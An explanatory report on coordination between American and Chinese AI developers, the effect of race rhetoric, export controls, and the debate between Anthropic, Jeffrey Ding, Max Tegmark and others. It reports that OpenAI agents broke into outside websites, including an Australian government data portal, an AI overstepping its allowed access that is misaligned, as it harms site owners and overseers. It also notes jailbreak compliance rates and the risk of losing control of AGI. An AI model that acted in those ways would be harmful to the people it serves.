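# Coordination between American and Chinese AI developers, and whether talk of a race makes it harder

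## The developers, the two governments and what coordination would involve

Almost all of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are American or Chinese, and each government treats the other as its main rival in the technology. Officials in both countries also worry about some of the same dangers, including hacking carried out by AI and AI helping people make biological weapons. Coordination here means any arrangement in which rival developers or governments adjust what they do in light of each other. People disagree about how much coordination is possible between the United States and China, and about whether constant talk of a race makes it harder by pushing companies to move faster than they otherwise would.

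### The developers and their governments

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In the United States the term usually means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. These three have a clear lead, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, though Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also work at the frontier. Elon Musk's xAI is also a frontier developer.

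China has three start-ups and three large internet companies in or near this group. The start-ups are DeepSeek, whose cheap R1 model shook stock markets in January 2025; Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. The internet companies are Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. American models are still somewhat ahead, but rankings change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and fell to ninth by mid-September as newer American models came out, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

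Chinese developers depend on American technology to different degrees. Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on overseas data centres full of Nvidia chips, the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA for *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on Chinese processors. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 brings some of those overseas data centres under export controls, which legally limit the sale of certain goods abroad.

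The US government's relationship with American AI developers changed abruptly in 2026. An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary framework for the most capable models and disclaimed any power to license them. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. Mythos's skill at hacking had alarmed officials. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and the administration cleared a general launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, calls this licensing in all but name.

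Then in September the White House turned to self-regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (President Trump has ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of checks they promised: internal controls on each model, a team that tests those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

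China's AI developers are mainly private firms, not arms of the state. Qian's *China's AI Landscape* examines more than 6,000 entries in the registry where companies must file public-facing models before launch. It found that private firms had dominated both the building and the deployment of models since 2023, and that most state bodies on the list were making narrow tools such as customer-service assistants. The registry leaves out military and purely internal work, so it does not show what the state does in private. Beijing does support the private firms. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups and a national network that pools computing resources.

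The Chinese government has tightened its control over the country's AI developers. Top AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced limits on foreign travel since early 2026, and by September some executives' spouses and children also needed approval to travel abroad, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. In October the Ministry of Commerce proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, with possible limits on any model it deems "world-leading".

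Coordination among developers depends on what the two governments allow, so a chief executive in either country has limited freedom to make agreements with a rival in the other. A senior DeepSeek researcher who wanted to discuss safety in San Francisco might first need Beijing's permission to travel, and the Commerce Department can override an American company's promise of a joint release policy.

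### Three levels of coordination

Proposals for coordination range from a telephone line to a treaty. One way to sort them is by how much a side would lose if the other cheated, which roughly determines how much trust it needs before signing.

Exchanging information is the least demanding form of coordination. The leading example is the incident channel that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up in September 2026, through which each government would warn the other of a serious event involving AI. OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had already broken into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure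 the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A warning embarrasses the sender but gives away little else, and a government that receives a false one can still investigate for itself. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University similarly told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that the channel does not require strategic trust first, only an admission that both sides are vulnerable.

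A hotline between the two governments works only if someone answers it. Chinese officials left an existing military telephone link unused during the 2023 balloon incident, according to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Governments can also share only what they know, and no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, treats this gap as more urgent than the hotline itself. State laws fill part of the gap. New York's RAISE Act gives companies about 72 hours to notify the authorities, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, which also notes that Chinese rules call for rapid reporting of serious incidents. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025),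 a review of thirty companies, found that 60% of the American firms and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks from their products. These figures cover only public disclosure, and a company that publishes nothing may still report to its regulator.

Common practice is a more demanding form of coordination. With shared testing before release, for example, developers in both countries would run the same tests, such as whether a model helps with biological weapons, and hold back any model that failed. The two governments are still some way from this. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 only that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities have begun to build their own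 safety benchmark.

Sharing test results is difficult because they show a rival what a model can do. A good test of hacking ability is also close to a list of attacks that work, and GCSP expects some evaluations to stay classified for similar reasons. Each side must also believe that the other released the same model it tested. Disclosure is limited so far. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results alongside any release in the previous year, according to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review.

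Developers can adopt similar practices without any agreement, though. Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from general release because of what hackers could do with it. By November, Tencent and Moonshot were cutting offensive cyber skills from their own new models, and Alibaba had released its latest flagship without the weights (the trained parameters that let anyone download, run and modify a model). Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, connect these moves to signals from Beijing. In December, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek published its own conditions for opening the weights of its most capable models. This is convergence rather than coordination in any strong sense, because a company that adopted such a rule on its own can drop it without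 consulting the others.

Restraint means agreed limits on development itself. For example, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, published before the September talks, proposes that the two governments look into slowing frontier work together. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for "voluntary slowdowns" until developers had shared safety standards. Anthropic had said in June that slowing down would probably be good, but conceded that a pause would be extraordinarily hard to enforce.

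Agreeing to restrain AI development takes more trust than agreeing to share information. A government that shares an incident report with a dishonest partner risks only a little embarrassment, but one that halts its best developers while the other side secretly keeps training loses its position, perhaps for good. Each party would therefore need ways to verify that the other is keeping the agreement, and the checks would have to reach into data centres that both countries regard as strategic assets. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

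### Race, dominance and alliance

American writing about China and AI uses competitive language of several kinds, and critics often lump them together.

Race framing describes AI development as a contest between nations that one side will win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, looked forward in his June 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* to the point when "it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". Dominance rhetoric goes further and treats lasting superiority over the other country as the goal. A mild official example is a June 2026 White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, whose stated aim is that the United States "remains the global leader in AI innovation". Trump has put it more strongly, promising "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence".

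Alliance rhetoric, also called the entente strategy, is the claim that a coalition of democracies should secure a lead in AI and then set terms for others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made an influential version of this claim in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He hoped for a world in which "democracies lead on the world stage" and may turn their superiority in AI into a lasting advantage.

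In practice, writers mix race rhetoric with alliance rhetoric. Aschenbrenner, for example, wanted the winner of the race to offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. The distinction still matters, because a Chinese reader who hears that America must remain dominant forever has less reason to negotiate than one who hears that America will offer terms later.

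Much of this language rests on a forecast that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), which collects the statements by Aschenbrenner and Amodei quoted above, calls the dominance doctrine. In this forecast, AI systems at some point do most AI research themselves. From then on the leader's progress compounds, and a small gap grows into one that nobody can close. The leader then uses its systems for weapons and cyber operations, and can disable its rivals' defences with little loss to itself. Someone who believes all of this will think a lead of a few months is worth almost any risk, but doubting any one step leaves much less reason to hurry.

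### How words might become pressure

Competitive pressure is the incentive to develop or release AI faster, or to spend less on safety, because a rival might get ahead. It would exist without talk of a race, since OpenAI would face it from Anthropic even if China had no AI industry. People disagree about whether such talk adds to the pressure, but it could do so in two ways.

Talk of a race could make coordination harder by changing what each side expects of the other. A Chinese official who reads that Washington means to win and keep its lead might conclude that American developers will not slow down, even if Chinese developers pause. The sensible response would then be to speed up, which American officials would take as proof that the race is real. There is some evidence for the early steps in this process. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China regards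 America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem in their AI competition. But that is one consultant's account of a Chinese view, and it doesn't show that anybody trained a model sooner because of it. Chinese officials could also draw much the same conclusion from American chip restrictions, even if every speech were friendly.

Talk of a race can also have effects within a country, by changing what a government lets its own developers do or what it pays for. The preamble to the White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits American leadership partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* recalls that the administration had opposed limits on frontier laboratories from 2025 by citing the need to compete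 with China. If that argument prevents a safety rule from being adopted, developers face more pressure from one another, whether or not Beijing takes any notice of it.

This second route is more clearly documented, but fear of falling behind does not always decide policy. The same administration pulled two of Anthropic's models ten days after signing the order, so alarm about what a model can do can outweigh that fear. Not every subsidy comes from race talk, either. RAND found in 2025 that discussion in Beijing centred on economic and industrial uses of AI, while some in Washington spoke of a "race to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most human work).

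### The security dilemma

Rivals can also alarm each other without hostile words. In what students of international relations call the security dilemma, one side takes a step to protect itself, the other cannot tell whether it is preparing to attack, and the other's precautions then look like a threat in return. Both sides can end up less safe even if safety is all they want. For example, Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. Seen from China, an American company had a powerful hacking tool, American institutions had access to it, and Chinese officials had asked for access without success. According to another contributor to ChinaFile, the reaction there combined worry about China's defences with new urgency about building offensive capabilities. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI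 models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by July Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, partly because of concern about Mythos. If most of the pressure arises this way, softer language will do little to relieve it, and the remedy is to let each side see what the other is doing.

### Five views

Most positions on coordination between American and Chinese AI developers fall into five groups. Some people hold that democracies must secure a lead in AI before they deal with China. Others answer that talk of a race is itself dangerous. A third group thinks both countries would gain from agreed limits on development, and a fourth would have them compete freely and talk only about crises. The fifth group consists of Chinese officials, researchers and companies, whose views do not correspond neatly to the American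 ones.

Much of the disagreement is about a few questions of fact. One is whether a lead in AI would last, and whether whoever held it could use it to dictate terms. Another is whether Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did, and whether anyone could check. A third is whether talk of winning changes what companies and governments do or mostly describes a rivalry that would exist anyway.

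## The view that democracies must secure a lead before dealing with China

Many people who run American AI companies think the United States and its allies should get well ahead of China in AI and then negotiate with it. They don't usually oppose talks in the meantime, but they argue that a country bargaining from rough equality will get poor terms or no deal, and that a long lead would let it be careful with the technology and generous with its rivals. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have made this argument in the most detail.

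### How Amodei's argument developed

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei saw no reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, since it would also improve propaganda and surveillance. He concluded that democracies would have to ensure that it did. His "current guess" at how to do this was an "entente strategy", a term he credited to a forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines.

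The coalition would then have "robust military superiority" as a stick and a share of AI's benefits as a carrot for any country that supported it. Amodei compared the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the holdouts would grow isolated and eventually decide they were better off taking the same deal. In the best case this would lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

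Three months later, DeepSeek's R1 seemed to undercut the plan to withhold chips. If a Chinese company could build a near-frontier model cheaply with the chips it already had, withholding more might achieve little. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that falling costs do not reduce the demand for chips, because more capable models are worth so much that companies spend the savings on building them. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips. He argued that smuggling could not make up the difference, because smugglers can hide a billion dollars of trade but not a hundred billion.

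On this account, export controls determine whether China gets very powerful AI at the same time as America. If China can get millions of chips, both countries will have such AI, and China may pull ahead because it can direct more of its talent and industry to military uses. If it can't, only America and its allies will have it, at least for a while, and their lead might compound into a lasting one. Amodei added in a footnote that he wanted to prevent Chinese military dominance, not to deny the Chinese people AI's benefits in science and medicine.

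Soon afterwards, in an interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, Amodei gave his clearest explanation of how a lead would make people safer. He thought the largest possible gap was about two years. With that lead, he said, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" making sure that American systems were safe, and America would still be eighteen months ahead. Without a lead, there would be no spare time for that work. He also called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down.

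American companies can escape this problem because one law can bind them all. Amodei saw no such law binding America and China, only "Hobbesian international anarchy". He was sceptical of cooperation with China but thought America should try it, and guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer. He said that only compelling evidence of a threat to every country would persuade two rivals to stop, and told people who want a pause that their first task should be to find it.

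When Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the lead a "buffer" that democracies could use to build AI more carefully. He admitted a "genuine tension" between taking care and staying ahead. He also did not assume that democracies could be trusted with the technology. His list of those who might use AI to seize power puts the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies that are competitive in AI second, and it also includes AI companies.

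Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), described the coalition more fully. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI, and renounce AI-powered repression. He thought the stakes justified this because a nation three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met the standards, and he wrote that "ideally, the entire world would eventually join".

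In principle, China could join the coalition. But the Communist Party would have to give up much of its surveillance system and accept rules written by other governments, so it is hard to imagine the current leadership applying. For China as it is now, the coalition is mostly a plan for containment.

### The argument of "2028"

Anthropic published *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* on May 14, 2026, between those two essays. The paper uses Amodei's reasoning to argue for particular policies.

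The argument starts with the concern that AI could remove a limit on repression, because authoritarian governments have always needed people to do the watching, censoring and arresting. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data on a large scale, and to China's sales of similar tools abroad. It also expects that a government with a new military ability in hacking or drone swarms could field it "in weeks, not years". If a Chinese developer had built Mythos first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it.

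Anthropic considers compute the decisive input, and it is also where the democracies' advantage is largest. The paper cites one estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another estimate is that America would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, so an advantage in chips should lead to an advantage in models.

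But Chinese models were only months behind when Anthropic wrote this. It attributed the small gap to the talent of Chinese researchers, along with smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The emphasis on rented data centres was new. In early 2025 Amodei had told ChinaTalk that they were a less immediate concern because America could cut off access at any moment.

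If Washington closed these routes, Anthropic thinks the democracies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". In its first scenario, they have done so by 2028 and their lead is still growing. China doesn't match what American developers release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, the routes stay open. Chinese models trail by a few months, but Chinese firms and agencies adopt them faster, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries.

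Kimi K3's high ranking in July 2026 fits Anthropic's account only if loopholes explain most of Moonshot's success. American export controls now cover some of Moonshot's and Alibaba's overseas data centres, which will soon test this part of the argument. If compute matters as much as Anthropic believes, both companies should start to lose ground.

Anthropic argues that close competition weakens safety, because having Chinese developers near the frontier would increase competitive pressure in both countries and make governments hesitate to regulate. The paper supports this with figures on Chinese practice. As of 2025, only three of thirteen leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. When US government testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared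 with 8% for American models. These figures show that Chinese developers took fewer precautions, but not that close competition was the cause or that American developers would use a longer lead to be more careful.

Anthropic holds that prospects for dealing with China "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". The paper gives little support for this beyond the point that a big lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing. Amodei had told ChinaTalk more about his reasoning. He expected the world to need some form of international governance for AI in the long run, and hoped America would lead in setting it up. He feared that if America negotiated from weakness, "we'll just get dominated".

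The case for waiting is stronger if China's intentions are hostile. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that the Chinese Communist Party does not want coexistence and seeks "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies. If that is right, an offer made while the two countries are level would achieve little. Still, Anthropic supports safety discussions with Chinese experts now, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel when America's lead was far short of two years. The claim that a lead must come first is more plausible for agreements that require major concessions, such as limits on development, than for exchanges of information.

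Anthropic objects to calling the competition a "race", because the word "can give the false impression that there is a finish line". It prefers to describe an ongoing contest for advantage. Yet the paper that makes this objection also refers to a "race for compute" and "the tools for AI dominance", and it closes by supporting those who want democracies to be "winning in 2028". The preferred wording may not reassure the Chinese government much either, because a permanent contest, unlike a race, has no end at which America could stop holding China back.

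### OpenAI and other American developers

OpenAI has made the same kind of argument for at least as long. In July 2024, three months before Amodei's essay, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a US-led coalition to make sure that "democratic AI" defeated "authoritarian AI" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*). In January 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told Fox News that "this is really like a zero-sum race".

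Two months later, Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House that America's lead over China "is not wide and is narrowing". He proposed sorting countries into three tiers for exports. China and a few countries aligned with it would make up the lowest tier and have no access to "democratic AI systems".

In his letter, Lehane also cited China as a reason to override state AI laws. He argued that states can enforce their rules more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the rules give China an advantage. He wanted relief from laws on frontier model security, among others, and his example was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks. The letter supports Anthropic's claim about close competition better than the figures in Anthropic's own paper do, because a leading developer that saw its country's lead shrinking asked the government for lighter safety rules. A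 less charitable reading is that any company that dislikes regulation can use the same argument, however large the lead is.

OpenAI's position has since softened. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026), Lehane praised the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as groundwork for a US-led global framework.

OpenAI has also become more willing than Anthropic to involve China early. Hours before Trump met Xi in May 2026, Lehane said that America could use its lead to create a global governance body with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). His model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, to which China belongs. In July, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and provide the technology to countries and companies that "participate and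 follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

Offering access in exchange for following rules resembles Amodei's carrot. The two companies differ on timing, since OpenAI would use America's existing lead and Anthropic wants a much larger one first. They also differ on chips. Later in July, Altman still described AI as a contest between democracies and authoritarians, but Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*, described Anthropic as taking the harder line by demanding tighter export controls.

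Other American developers also want American leadership in AI, but they don't always agree with Anthropic on how to achieve it. Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter that asked policymakers not to restrict open-weight models, and Google signed a day later. News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) notes that Anthropic was the only major frontier developer that neither signed the letter nor supported it in public. Anthropic worries that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

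### Jeffrey Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how new technologies spread through economies and armies, attacked Anthropic's paper in his newsletter, ChinAI, about two weeks after it came out. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he compared the company's confidence to religious faith and listed seven assumptions that he thought were unfounded. He also complained that the paper had received little criticism, partly because many of the people best placed to criticise it now work for Anthropic or hope to.

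Ding first criticizes the timeline. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that transformative AI would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic later gave the date as 2028. Ding says he has heard since 2017 that such AI is two years away. But the delay is smaller than he suggests, and there may be none. Anthropic wrote that it expects transformative AI "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with Amodei's forecast.

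In a comment below the post, one of Ding's readers complained more generally that, apart from a single sentence, Ding dismisses the possibility that AI will improve massively within a short time by helping to build its successors. The complaint is mostly fair. Ding's main evidence is an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, and for a time had to spend every Friday cleaning up after the AI. The cleanup was a real burden, but a small one compared with the pace of progress. As Amodei pointed out, AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies by June 2026, four years after they could barely produce a coherent line.

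Ding's argument is stronger when he distinguishes having a capability from using it. His research on more than ten general-purpose technologies found that they took a long time to spread. Electricity changed armies over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. Ding also doubts the assumption in Anthropic's second scenario that China would put AI to use faster than America. Chinese businesses, for example, have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

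Hacking looks like an exception to this history. According to Anthropic, the developers of Firefox, with access to Mythos, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A tool that finds software flaws can be useful almost at once, whereas an army has to retrain and reorganise before it can fight in a new way. So a lead of a year or two might matter a great deal in cyber operations but much less on a battlefield. Ding is not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders. He does see some validity in the worry that the Party would get early access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, because Chinese regulations may require developers to report the flaws they find.

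He also objects that Anthropic allows for only two outcomes, democratic leadership or authoritarian rule. Americans once expected the internet to spread democracy, and he thinks the fear that Chinese AI will spread repression repeats that mistake in reverse. The technology also doesn't divide neatly by country. For example, Perplexity, an American start-up, lets its subscribers use one of Moonshot's models.

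Anthropic's paper, which presents its scenarios as hypothetical illustrations, leaves out an obvious third case, in which America is far ahead of China but American developers keep racing one another and so do not use the lead for safety. Amodei's essays discuss dangers from democracies and companies at some length, and he argues that a common legal framework can restrain American companies. But in January 2026 he complained that policymakers had largely rejected even modest proposals. His case for a lead depends on domestic rules strong enough to make companies use it for safety, and Congress has not passed them.

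Ding's most important objection for coordination is that tighter chip controls "will undermine cooperation" with China, especially if governments later want to verify an agreement through checks built into the chips themselves. Ding doesn't explain why, but an obvious reason is that checks built into American chips would reveal little about Chinese developers that had switched to Huawei. He allows that the controls may be justified despite this drawback and asks only that their supporters acknowledge it.

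Ding has also warned that controls could speed up China's efforts to build an independent chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began and has still not caught up. Amodei conceded in 2025 that China probably would catch up over 10 to 15 years, but called that period "almost irrelevant" because he expected the critical years to fall between 2026 and 2030. Ding largely agrees that the case for controls depends on timing, but he expects AI to take longer to have a major effect. If it takes a decade or more, he argues, the controls do more harm and less good. Neither of Anthropic's replies deals with verification, which an agreement on limits would need whenever powerful AI arrives.

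Ding also doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer, and cites a formal model of AI races in which a lead's effect on safety depends on the circumstances.

### Max Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT whose group works on AI safety, rejected the entente strategy in the same month that Amodei proposed it. Ding doubts that AI will become powerful as fast as Anthropic expects, but Tegmark (2024) accepted in *The Hopium Wars* that it might, and argued that this made the strategy disastrous.

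Tegmark thinks the race to AGI is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one reaches the finish, unlike an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser. His reason is that developers will learn to build AGI before anyone learns to control it. If the West scales up quickly, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. The country that builds AGI first will then lose control of it, and the other country will be no safer.

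As an alternative, Tegmark proposes that countries go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning systems that people can control and use for specific goals, such as driving cars or discovering drugs. Each country would set national safety standards, as it already does for medicines and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its developers could give quantitative guarantees, like the failure rates that regulators demand of jet engines. Tegmark thinks America and China would both adopt such standards out of self-interest, without needing to trust each other. They could then harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow.

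Mutual restraint works only if both governments are convinced that AGI is uncontrollable. A government that sees a reasonable chance of controlling it has a strong military motive to keep building while its rival waits. Medicines are a poor comparison because no country gains power over another by approving an unsafe drug. Amodei argued more generally in January 2026 that authoritarian countries would carry on if the democracies stopped, and he saw no meaningful way to enforce a halt.

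A commenter on Tegmark's post argued that the disagreement depends on whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than lasting authoritarianism. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, and guessed that he would give permanent authoritarian rule a 50–75% chance if nobody acted to prevent it. With those odds, a careful race looks like the lesser risk. Tegmark thinks any race to AGI would probably end in loss of control, so he sees nothing to gain from one. Two people can therefore both take the dangers seriously and still disagree about racing. It also matters whether a developer could safely test a dangerous system in a sealed laboratory, because it could then reach AGI first without releasing it.

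Amodei and Tegmark have moved closer on domestic rules. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that independent testers examine frontier models and that the government have the power to block unsafe ones, much as the US aviation regulator does with aircraft. Tegmark had made the same comparison in 2024, but he would restrict the development of uncontrollable AGI, while Amodei's proposal is mainly about release. Amodei expects that tougher measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". In September he went further and called for a global slowdown, although America did not yet have anything like the lead his strategy requires, and Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed him, according to Raj (2026), in *Sam Altman urges caution on AI*.

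## The view that the story of a race is itself a source of danger

Tegmark objects to racing itself, while other researchers think the story of a race can do damage even if nobody is racing yet. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, made an early version of this case in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which later critics still cite. They wrote it in late 2017, a few months after the Chinese government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030.

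### Three separate dangers

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the dangers of race rhetoric, of an actual race, and of somebody winning it. The rhetoric can do harm by itself, because people who expect disaster if a rival gets ahead have little patience for a long public discussion of how to use AI well. An actual race would tempt developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict between countries more likely, whoever came first. And a winner might hold power that nobody else could check, even if it had built its systems safely.

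These dangers call for different remedies. More accurate descriptions of China might calm the rhetoric, but a race already under way would require agreements and ways to verify them. Neither remedy would restrain a country that had already won. The disagreement with Amodei is partly about how much weight each danger deserves, since he worries a great deal about what happens if China wins and much less about the effects of warning that it might.

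Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the race rhetoric reflected real changes, such as research groups competing for a small pool of talent and governments announcing ambitious goals. But they wanted people to describe AI development in ways that would encourage collaboration. Defence experts soon came to share their worry about such rhetoric. *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from CNAS, a Washington think tank on national security, warned that the idea of an AI arms race misread the risks of AI and added new ones.

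Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They argue that America might lose the race to China, and that the race could also lead to war. AI is harder for governments to count or measure than missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might also strike first.

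The remaining risk, which Tegmark stressed, is that humans lose control of the technology. Racing would leave less time for research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and would make developers more secretive about their findings. Rendall and colleagues also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then use part of it to work on safety. The plan assumes that China would let America reach superintelligence without attacking, and that an American government would choose caution once it was ahead.

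### A race with one country in it

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in May 2025 with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which has since become a book chapter. By then the story had a stronger form, in which the first country to reach superintelligence permanently dominates the world. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it plausible that a leading developer could at some point make its advantage permanent, but he denies that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", he writes in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, and he sees only one country trying. He concludes that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", though he allows that some of them believe it.

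In his view, the race to AGI that does exist is mostly among companies based in the United States. This matters for coordination because, as Amodei pointed out, one law can bind all American companies. If most of the competitive pressure on OpenAI comes from Anthropic and Google, Congress could relieve much of it without Beijing's consent. But the story that a Chinese rival is close behind gives Congress a reason not to pass such a law, which is the one remedy it fully controls.

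Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries that people who back many of the same policies have very different ideas of what is at stake. Some officials want their country to reach superintelligence first and gain lasting power. Others think that is fantasy but want to stay ahead in a technology they see as important but ordinary. A foreign government can't easily tell which group it is dealing with. He doubts that nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had disagreed that much about what the weapons could do.

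Much of the evidence about China comes from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in spring 2026. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote it, drawing on their joint research, so it is not an independent check on his claim. It reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted attempt to centralise computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would need. Beijing's main AI plan focuses on spreading AI applications through the economy. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

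But low spending is weak evidence of low ambition. A company that wants AGI but can't get enough chips or capital looks much like one that isn't trying. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese laboratories with their present resources. That suggests they might behave differently with more resources. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is therefore more convincing about the Chinese state than about Chinese developers.

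Government behaviour may be changing too. Rendall and colleagues argue that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, which is odd for a government bent on winning. But China's travel curbs and America's new rule on overseas data centres suggest that both countries are moving towards tighter controls. Although these measures are still much milder than nuclear secrecy, they make it harder to argue that nobody is racing than it was in 2025.

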